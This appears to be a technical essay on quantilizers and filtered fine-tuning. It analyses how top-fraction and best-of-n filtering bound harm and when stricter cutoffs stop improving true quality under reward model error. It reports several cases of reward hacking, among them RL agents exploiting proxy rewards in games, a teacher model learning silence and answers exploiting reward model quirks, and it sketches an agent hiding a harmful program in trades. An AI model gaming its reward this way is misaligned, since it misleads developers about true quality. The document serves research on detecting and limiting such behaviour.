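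Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a related result about rewards in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the base model's rewards have a heavy tail, so that extreme values are not exponentially rare, a policy can reach any desired mean reward with a KL from the base model as close to zero as you like. To raise the mean by about c, the policy gives answers with a reward above t a total probability of about c/t. The KL shrinks toward zero as t grows.

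Real reward models may be less exposed to this. Kwa and colleagues found that the rewards from Starling 7B-alpha on text from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high reward. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would gain only 0.026 in mean reward, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the base model, because the base model was so unlikely to write that sequence. A trick that already appears in 1% of the base model's answers is a more realistic danger, and limiting KL divergence does little to prevent it.

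### The base model must be acceptably safe

The guarantee is only relative to the base model. If the base model gives dangerous advice in one answer in 50, a top-10% filter can raise that to one in five without breaking the guarantee.

Taylor's example of a base distribution is human behaviour, which nobody can write down as a distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests sampling from a language model with a prompt that describes a good person doing the task. The model might instead imitate someone who only believes they are good. Asking for an unusually capable person makes the answers more useful but makes the base distribution more dangerous, even before any filtering. A commenter on the post thinks an unsafe training distribution is a more serious problem than the trade-off between filtering and safety.

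A model that imitates people well on average can still do things they would never do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain that an imitator in a new situation has to give some probability to behaviour it can't rule out, and an optimizer can then seek out that behaviour. They trained a language model to play a teacher, with a reward for positive sentiment in a student's replies and a fixed limit on KL divergence from the base model, Mixtral-8x7B. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With 10 nats, it moved partway toward silence. GPT-3.5 judged the base model better than the 10-nat teacher in 85% of comparisons.

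Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations would have a teacher who kept silent like this. So the teacher's behaviour was probably further from human behaviour than from that of the base model, which imitates humans. The experiment used reinforcement learning, but a filter depends on the base model in the same way. If the base model is at most five times as likely as a careful person to write any given answer, then the model filtered to its top 10% of answers is at most 50 times as likely. Next-token training doesn't guarantee that factor-of-five limit, because it penalizes a model only lightly for adding things people wouldn't write.

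Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the person gives it. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation to it.

According to MIRI, quantilizers can behave poorly even with a base distribution of ordinary human actions, if those actions are often very good or very bad. The benefits and harms may balance on average, but a quantilizer can multiply the harms by 1/q without multiplying the benefits.

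### The cutoff must apply to each prompt

A fixed-score threshold has a different factor on every prompt. The overall acceptance rate A still gives a bound of 1/A, but only on the average cost of the kept data, so the cost on a difficult prompt can exceed it. For the earlier pair of prompts with acceptance rates of 0.5 and 0.01, the bound is 3.9 for the pooled data and 100 for the hard prompt alone.

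Top-k of n has the same factor on every prompt. A percentile threshold does too, but its percentiles have to be estimated from samples. Sessa and colleagues found such estimates effective even with a limited number of samples, although a small sample isn't enough to locate a cutoff as strict as the top 1%.

### The student must copy the kept answers

Taylor's quantilizer samples directly from the top fraction, while fine-tuning trains a student to imitate that fraction. Suppose a harmful behaviour appears in one base answer in a million, and the student shows it in 1% of its answers but otherwise copies the kept pool perfectly. The behaviour is then 10,000 times as common as in the base model, but the student's loss is only about 0.01 nats per answer above the minimum. A developer would probably never notice so small a difference in loss.

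The guarantee also depends on how the developer samples from the student. At temperature zero, the student gives the same answer every time, however unlikely that answer was under the base model, so the guarantee no longer applies. Carey makes the same point about agents that trade reward off against similarity to human demonstrations and then settle on a single action. In a continuous space of actions, their hidden losses can be unlimited.

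An author at Forethought, replying to a reader's comment, calls training a quantilizer an open problem. The limit may be easier to enforce while the model writes its answer than during training. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a method for reducing copyright risk, guarantees that no text becomes more than e^K times as likely as under a safe reference model. The ratio for a whole text is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so the method gives each step a share of K and carries any unused allowance forward. A limit of 10 times over 150 tokens lets the probability of each token rise by only 1.5% on average.

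### Repeated filtering multiplies the factor

If the student copies perfectly and each round samples from the latest model, T rounds loosen the bound on harm from a factor of 1/q to 1/q^T. Three rounds of a top-10% filter therefore allow harm to grow a thousandfold. To stay within a factor of 10 over five rounds, a developer would have to keep 63% of the answers each round. RAFT's fifteen rounds of best-of-8 allow far more growth. Its small gain in reward doesn't imply a tighter bound, because rare behaviour can become far more common while the average reward hardly changes.

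The same multiplication can happen within one task. If an agent takes ten steps and a filter keeps the top 10% at each step, a particular sequence of steps can become ten billion times as likely. Ranking whole transcripts and keeping the top 10% limits the factor to 10. If each step does separate harm and the harms add up, filtering by step also multiplies expected harm by at most 10. The danger is greater when harm depends on a combination of steps that each look ordinary. For example, an agent that buys or sells one share a minute could, in principle, spell out a harmful computer program through its sequence of trades.

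### Is a quantilizer just a maximizer with a short output?

Some critics argue that a quantilizer is nearly equivalent to a maximizer that can output only log₂(1/q) bits. Suppose the maximizer picks from a numbered list of samples from the base distribution. The first 1,024 samples have a good chance of including one in the top 1/1,024, and the maximizer needs only ten bits to give its number. Conversely, if the base distribution gives every ten-bit plan a probability of about 1/1,024, a quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 will do about as well as the best ten-bit plan. Since a short output can still do great damage, the critics conclude that quantilizing adds no safety.

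The second half of this argument depends on the base distribution, which makes the objection a reason to worry about that distribution. The argument works if the base picks bit strings or computer programs at random, because a short but dangerous program is then a fairly likely draw. Under a distribution of ordinary human answers, a dangerous plan might have a probability of one in a trillion, even if it is short to describe. Ten bits of selection would raise that to only about one in a billion.

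Strong selection of this kind takes many samples. Ten bits take about 1,000 samples for each kept answer, and 20 bits take about a million. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that developers would probably gain more capability from larger models and longer training than from this kind of selection. This objection is weaker for filtered fine-tuning, because the extra samples are generated during training and the model then generates only one answer per user request.

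### Some harms are too large to multiply by ten

A tenfold increase in clumsy phrasing may be tolerable, but the same increase in the chance of helping someone build a weapon is not, unless the base chance is extremely small. To keep a harm with base rate p below a rate h, a top-fraction filter needs q to be at least p/h.

If people can recognize a harm, a developer can estimate p by inspecting the base model's answers. If 30,000 independent samples show no case of the harm, the base rate is below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, so the rate after a top-10% filter is below 1 in 1,000. Showing that the filtered rate is below one in a million would take 30 million samples with no case of the harm. The bound is therefore correct but hard to use for catastrophic harms.

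Safety also conflicts with the most ambitious uses. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* observes that a random good person is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve quantum chemistry. A filter strict enough to make solving quantum chemistry likely may also make taking over the world likely. I don't think the theory has a good answer to this for tasks well beyond what the base model can do. Taylor's "targeted-impact" variant is meant to get more of the benefit without a proportional increase in harm, by requiring low impact only within a specified domain.

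### How should a developer choose q?

The cost bound does not determine which value of q to use. *Embedded Agency* calls the fraction a risky knob because turning it seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

Gillen's reply, in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023), is to set q from a limit on how wrong the proxy can be. Carey's guarantee shows how this could work. When the reward model never underrates answers, the guaranteed quality is E_Q[U] − k/q, where k is the average amount by which the model overrates base answers. Loosening the filter slightly adds answers that score at the cutoff, which raises the guarantee as long as the cutoff is higher than the guarantee. The best q therefore makes the two equal. The table shows results for normally distributed scores, with k and the guarantee in standard deviations.

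| Average overrating k | Best q | Guaranteed quality, relative to the mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.3% | 2.72 |
| 0.01 | 2.6% | 1.94 |
| 0.1 | 18% | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.00 |

A developer who knows k can therefore derive q from it, but the result is sensitive to k and depends heavily on the assumption that errors go only one way. If the errors average zero and the reward model can underrate answers by up to one standard deviation, keeping the top 82% gives the best guarantee, a gain of only 0.10. A developer who wants to justify a top-10% filter needs evidence about how the errors are distributed, because the worst case alone would justify hardly any filtering.

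### Carey's tests in three games

Carey tested quantilization at a 2019 workshop on safe machine learning, with three games in which the proxy reward differs from true performance.

| Game | Human demonstrations | Proxy reward | True performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reaching the goal quickly |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Time before the episode ends plus distance moved |
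| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers |

Carey's method closely resembles filtered fine-tuning. Carey ranked the human demonstrations by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q, with q between 0.5 and 0.01, and trained a neural network to imitate them. Carey compared this network with one that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

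The reinforcement learning agents exploited the proxy in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers had better true performance than these agents in every game.

The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. Only the strictest one in Hopper (q = 0.01) was clearly better. The more lenient Hopper quantilizers made little difference, and those in Mountain Car and Video Pinball did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory predicted the best results in Video Pinball, the only game where hidden rewards have an upper limit and the guarantee therefore applies.

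Small datasets may explain part of this. At q = 0.01, about 38 demonstrations remain in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. The Hopper network also used the average predicted movement of each joint instead of sampling actions from the distribution it had learned. If half the demonstrators pushed a joint forward and half pushed it back, the network would hold it still, which none of them did. The density ratio for such an action has no upper bound. The experiments therefore test a practical imitation of quantilization more than Taylor's theorem.

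Few direct tests seem to have been done since then. LessWrong's *Quantilization* entry, last edited in December 2024, still describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. ReST's percentile cutoffs apply the same rule to a language model, but Gulcehre and colleagues reported the effect on reward, not on any harm that the reward model missed. A closer test would be to plant a known flaw in a reward model, measure how often the base model's answers exploit it, and check whether the trained model's answers exploit it at most 1/q times as often.

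## When does a stricter cutoff stop improving true quality?

A stricter cutoff always raises the average proxy reward of the kept answers. Whether it also raises their true quality depends on the reward model's errors near the top of its scale. Let Q(q) be the average true quality of the answers whose proxy reward lies in the top fraction q for their prompt. A stricter cutoff improves true quality when Q(q) rises as q shrinks.

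Tightening a cutoff slightly removes the answers that score right at it. The average goes up if those answers are worse than the other kept answers, and down if they are better. If g(q) is the average quality right at the cutoff, then

dQ/dq = (g(q) − Q(q)) / q

so quality stops improving when answers that barely pass are as good as the average answer that passes.

### With normal errors, quality never falls

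Suppose quality and proxy reward are jointly normal with correlation ρ. An answer whose reward is one standard deviation above average then has an expected quality ρ standard deviations above average. The quality gain is therefore ρ times the proxy gain, or ρ · φ(z)/q for a top-fraction filter. The table uses ρ = 0.7 and lists gains in standard deviations.

| Rule | Proxy gain | Quality gain | Gap | Correlation among kept answers |
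|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 1.23 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.87 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 2.36 | 1.01 | 0.25 |

As the cutoff gets stricter, the gap keeps widening, but quality keeps rising too. The falling correlation in the last column shows that the reward model gets steadily worse at telling the kept answers apart. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that when the error is independent of quality, this correlation falls all the way to zero, though extremely slowly. In the normal case, the falling correlation doesn't stop quality from rising.

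Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, use "benign" for cases like this one, where the correlation fades to zero but quality still approaches its maximum. They call Goodhart's law weak if average quality stays below some level short of the maximum, and strong if average quality approaches the minimum.

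They also allow the error to depend on quality. If a is the variance of quality, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, then average quality above a high score threshold m grows like

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

The covariance between the reward model's score and true quality is a + c. So if score and quality are jointly normal, a stricter cutoff raises average quality whenever the two are positively correlated, however weakly.

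### Heavy-tailed errors can flatten the curve or reverse it

Normally distributed errors are so rarely extreme that a very high score usually requires high quality too. If the errors have a heavier tail, a very high score is more likely to come from a large error than from high quality.

The table gives the average quality of the kept answers under two kinds of independent error, assuming quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first kind is exponential with a mean of 0.2. The second follows a power law, where the chance of an error above x is (0.2/x)³ for x ≥ 0.2.

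| Rule | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 50% | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Top 25% | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Top 10% | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Top 1% | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.81 | 0.62 |

With exponential error, quality stops rising once the filter keeps less than the top 20%. At stricter cutoffs, even a perfect answer needs some positive error to pass. Exponential error is memoryless, so answers that pass overshoot the cutoff by the same amount on average, however much error they needed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation between score and true quality among kept answers is then zero.

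With power-law error, quality peaks at 0.87 when the filter keeps the top 14%, then falls back toward 0.50 as the cutoff gets stricter. Poor answers need the most error to pass the cutoff, and under a power law, answers that needed more error tend to land further past it. The poor answers that pass therefore tend to have the highest scores. The overall correlation between reward and quality doesn't predict this decline, since it is higher for the power-law reward model, at 0.86 against 0.82.

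El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb that the kept fraction shouldn't go below √(1/ρ² − 1), which is 48% when the correlation ρ is 0.9. That looks far too cautious as a general rule. In the power-law example, the rule sets a minimum of 60%, but quality keeps rising until the kept fraction falls to 14%. In one of their own examples, where quality also follows a power law, the minimum is one in 256, but quality starts to decline only at around one in four million.

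Kwa and colleagues prove more general results for a filter that keeps everything above a rising threshold, assuming that error and quality are independent. If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit. If the error is subexponential and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, average quality returns to that of the unfiltered model. Subexponential means roughly that when two errors have a very large sum, nearly all of it almost always comes from one of them. Neither theorem covers exponential error.

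Papers define the severity of Goodhart effects differently. Kwa and colleagues call a return to the starting level of quality "catastrophic Goodhart", and the power-law column above meets that definition. The same column is strong by El-Mhamdi and Hoang's definition, which is based on a negative correlation among the kept answers, but only weak by the 2025 definition, because quality doesn't fall to its minimum.

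If errors in the reward score are independent of true quality, filtering can fail to raise average quality but can't lower it below the base model's average. A better answer can pass the cutoff with a less favorable error, so it passes at least as often as a worse one.

### Dependent errors can do damage even with light tails

For pass/fail quality, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats best-of-n as a competition between the upper tails of the score distributions for correct and incorrect answers. It shows that with normally distributed scores, performance can fall as n grows if the incorrect answers' scores vary a lot. This happens at large n if, for example, half of all answers are correct, correct answers' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect answers' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation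 of 1.5.

| Kept | Share correct |
|---|---|
| All | 50% |
| Top 30% | 66% |
| Top 12.5% | 63% |
| Top 2.3% | 50% |
| Top 0.26% | 26% |

This reward model scores correct answers higher on average, and its scores have no heavy tails. A strict enough filter still does worse than picking at random, because nearly all the highest scores go to incorrect answers.

A stricter cutoff can lower true quality even when the reward model's errors average zero at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores answers perfectly unless they are within one standard deviation of the average, where it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. Keeping the top 37% gives a quality gain of 0.74, but keeping the top 14% gives 0.57 and the top 2% only 0.32. Kwa and colleagues state that the gain goes to 0 in the limit,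 but it should go to 1, because the better answers within the noisy group still pass more often than the worse ones. The example still supports their point, because the gain would grow without limit if the same kind of noise were independent of quality.

Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which worse answers tend to have larger errors and the errors have a heavy tail. Quality follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 and a minimum of 0. Surprisingly, a lighter error tail makes quality fall faster as the score threshold rises. This effect disappears with a top-fraction filter. By their formulas, the average quality of the top fraction q is about q once the filter is strict enough, however heavy the tail. In an example from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the error has the same mean and variance at every level of quality but a heavier tail for worse answers, and average quality falls without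 limit as the cutoff gets stricter.

Real reward models probably have dependent errors. A reward model that overrates answers using one trick, like the 1% of answers in the earlier example, makes its largest errors on bad answers that use that trick.

### The 2022 curve

Gao and colleagues produced the best-known measurements of the turning point. Their proxy reward models had 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and a 6-billion-parameter "gold" model stood in for human judges. For best-of-n, with d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

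R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

The coefficient α is the initial rate of improvement, and β measures how quickly that rate falls. This form was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted well when tested up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, which Gao and colleagues interpret as greater robustness. More training data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. The size of the model writing the answers mattered less. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

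Individual results vary a lot around the averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 picked "A sponge", while best-of-100 picked a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. Best-of-30,000 picked a pothole, which had a slightly higher gold score than the sponge.

Independent normal noise can't explain the decline, since it would make β zero. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the decline to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Kwa and colleagues, who found roughly normal scores in the reward models they tested, suspect that error and quality are dependent. These explanations are compatible, because a reward model that fails on unfamiliar answers has errors that depend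 on the answer. Kwa and colleagues also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier-tailed errors.

Mroueh derives an upper bound of almost the same form for reinforcement learning. If the reward model's overestimate grows at least in proportion to KL, the true gain is at most a term in √KL minus a term in KL.

### Turning the peak into a cutoff

The curve peaks at the distance d = α/(2β), where the KL is α²/(4β²) and the gold score is α²/(4β). Gao and colleagues plot this distance but label it as the maximum score.

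The best-of-n sample count at the peak satisfies ln n − (n − 1)/n = KL. If the peak were at d = 2, or 4 nats, n would be 147. A top-fraction filter with the same KL keeps e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, of the answers. Matching the two rules by mean proxy gain instead gives 1.1%, and matching them by maximum density ratio gives 0.7%. Mean gain is probably the best match of the three, since Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning look much more alike when gold score is plotted against proxy score instead of KL. None of these conversions accounts for how the rules treat the very highest scores, where errors matter most.

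The sample count is also extremely sensitive to the fit. If the true peak were at d = 2.4 instead of 2, the best n would be about 860 instead of 147. But the curve is flat near its top. At d = 1.6, which takes only best-of-34, the gold score is still 96% of its maximum. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies can therefore stop well short of it, losing little gold score and saving most of the samples.

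### Measurements with current reward models

Aouad and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment in 2026 with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as proxies, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached at any n.

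That peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fit almost as well. Under either form, the peak rises slowly as M increases. The pattern persisted when realistic noise changed a third of the labels.

In their theory, the KL should grow like ln(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A top-fraction filter that keeps a fraction q of responses has a KL of ln(1/q), so ten times as many comparisons would justify a cutoff about ten times as strict. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the rule can't supply the cutoff itself. It also assumes that rewards are normally distributed. For the four prompts whose gold scores Aouad and colleagues examined, the scores had a longer tail on the low side, which suggests there may be less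 to gain at the top than a normal distribution implies.

A stricter cutoff can stop improving true quality early. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which 25% of the preference labels were noisy and best-of-n got worse beyond n = 16. Measured by KL, best-of-16 is about as strong as keeping the top 16%. Meta used 10 to 30 samples for Llama 3, a range that includes 16, but the reward models are too different to conclude that Meta's cutoff was too strict.

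*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same problem in robot controllers, where larger values of n increasingly favoured actions with overoptimistic scores. Picking at random with a preference for higher-scoring actions, instead of always taking the top one, helped only modestly at n = 75, and no single setting worked best for both safety and task completion.

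### Selecting answers is not the same as training on them

All these measurements come from selecting among sampled answers, without training on the selected ones. They describe the answers that filtered fine-tuning trains a model to imitate, but the trained model's own answers can differ from these.

RAFT's final model achieved about half the reward gain of one round of best-of-8, so a filter stricter than the point where true quality stops improving could still produce a model that hasn't reached that point. Repeated rounds make the model more likely to reach it. Since habits carry over between prompts more easily than insights do, training may also pass on the reward model's mistakes more readily than the merits of the chosen answers. If so, a trained model would have lower true quality than selected answers with the same proxy reward.

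Numbers from one training method may not apply to another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores than best-of-n but peaked at a higher gold score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-n but can work less well in RLHF than a less accurate one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also finds overoptimization in models trained with methods such as DPO. Their win rates, judged by GPT-4, followed the curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

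There is little evidence about how the cutoff affects true quality in filtered fine-tuning itself. RAFT's overoptimization test kept K fixed, and the ReST variants that people rated differed in more than their thresholds. Among the RAFT, ReST and Llama experiments, the translation runs by He and colleagues come closest to a proper test because they varied K and measured quality separately from the reward, although they used an automatic metric instead of human judges.

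### Checks that can locate the turning point

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can predict the point where optimization starts to do harm, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit on optimization. Developers using a filter are in a better position, because they can sample and score a large batch of answers, apply many cutoffs to it, and see which answers each cutoff would keep before training on any of them.

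The same batch can also simulate best-of-n at every smaller n. If a prompt has N scored answers ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best), the answer at rank i wins a random subset of n with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

Gao et al. and Aouad et al. both use this estimator. It is noisy when n is close to N, because it then depends on one or two answers per prompt.

The developer can score the batch with a **held-out reward model**, one that played no part in the filtering, and look for the cutoff where its average score stops rising. This takes little extra work, but it works only if the two models make different mistakes. Llama 2's check was weak in this respect because its two reward models shared some training data. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites similar evidence that ensembles, in which several reward models score each answer together, reduce reward hacking without eliminating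 it. A falling score from the second model is therefore strong evidence of a problem, but a score that keeps rising is only mildly reassuring.

**Human ratings at several cutoffs.** To test the condition at the start of this section, raters can score answers right at the cutoff and a random sample of everything above it. If the answers at the cutoff are as good as the rest, a stricter filter won't help. In the normal case with ρ = 0.7, the difference at the 10% cutoff is 0.33 standard deviations, and detecting it four times in five takes about 80 answers in each group. Comparing independent samples from the top 10% and the top 5% takes about 200 in each group, because half of the top 10% is also in the top 5%. Noisy raters increase both sample sizes.

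**Reading the accepted samples.** Averages can miss a new way of exploiting the reward model that a reader would spot quickly, such as the stray emoji in the RAFT experiment. The highest-scoring samples should be read first. Counting how often stock phrases appear also helps. If a phrase goes from 1% of the base model's answers to nearly 10% of those a top-10% filter keeps, the reward model is putting almost every answer that contains it in the top tenth. The phrase may mark good answers, but someone should read those answers to check that it does.

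Another check, derived in the tail-competition paper, uses only the shape of the score distribution to assess the risk of drawing too many samples. It works best when the scores of correct and incorrect answers form two separate humps, and it has not been tested on open-ended tasks.

All of these checks apply to the current model's answers. Each round of training changes the answers and may move the turning point, so the developer has to repeat the checks on fresh samples. Gao and colleagues estimate that collecting new human feedback and retraining the reward model between rounds would delay the decline in true quality during reinforcement learning. Their calculation assumes that each new reward model is as robust as the last, and they hadn't tested it.
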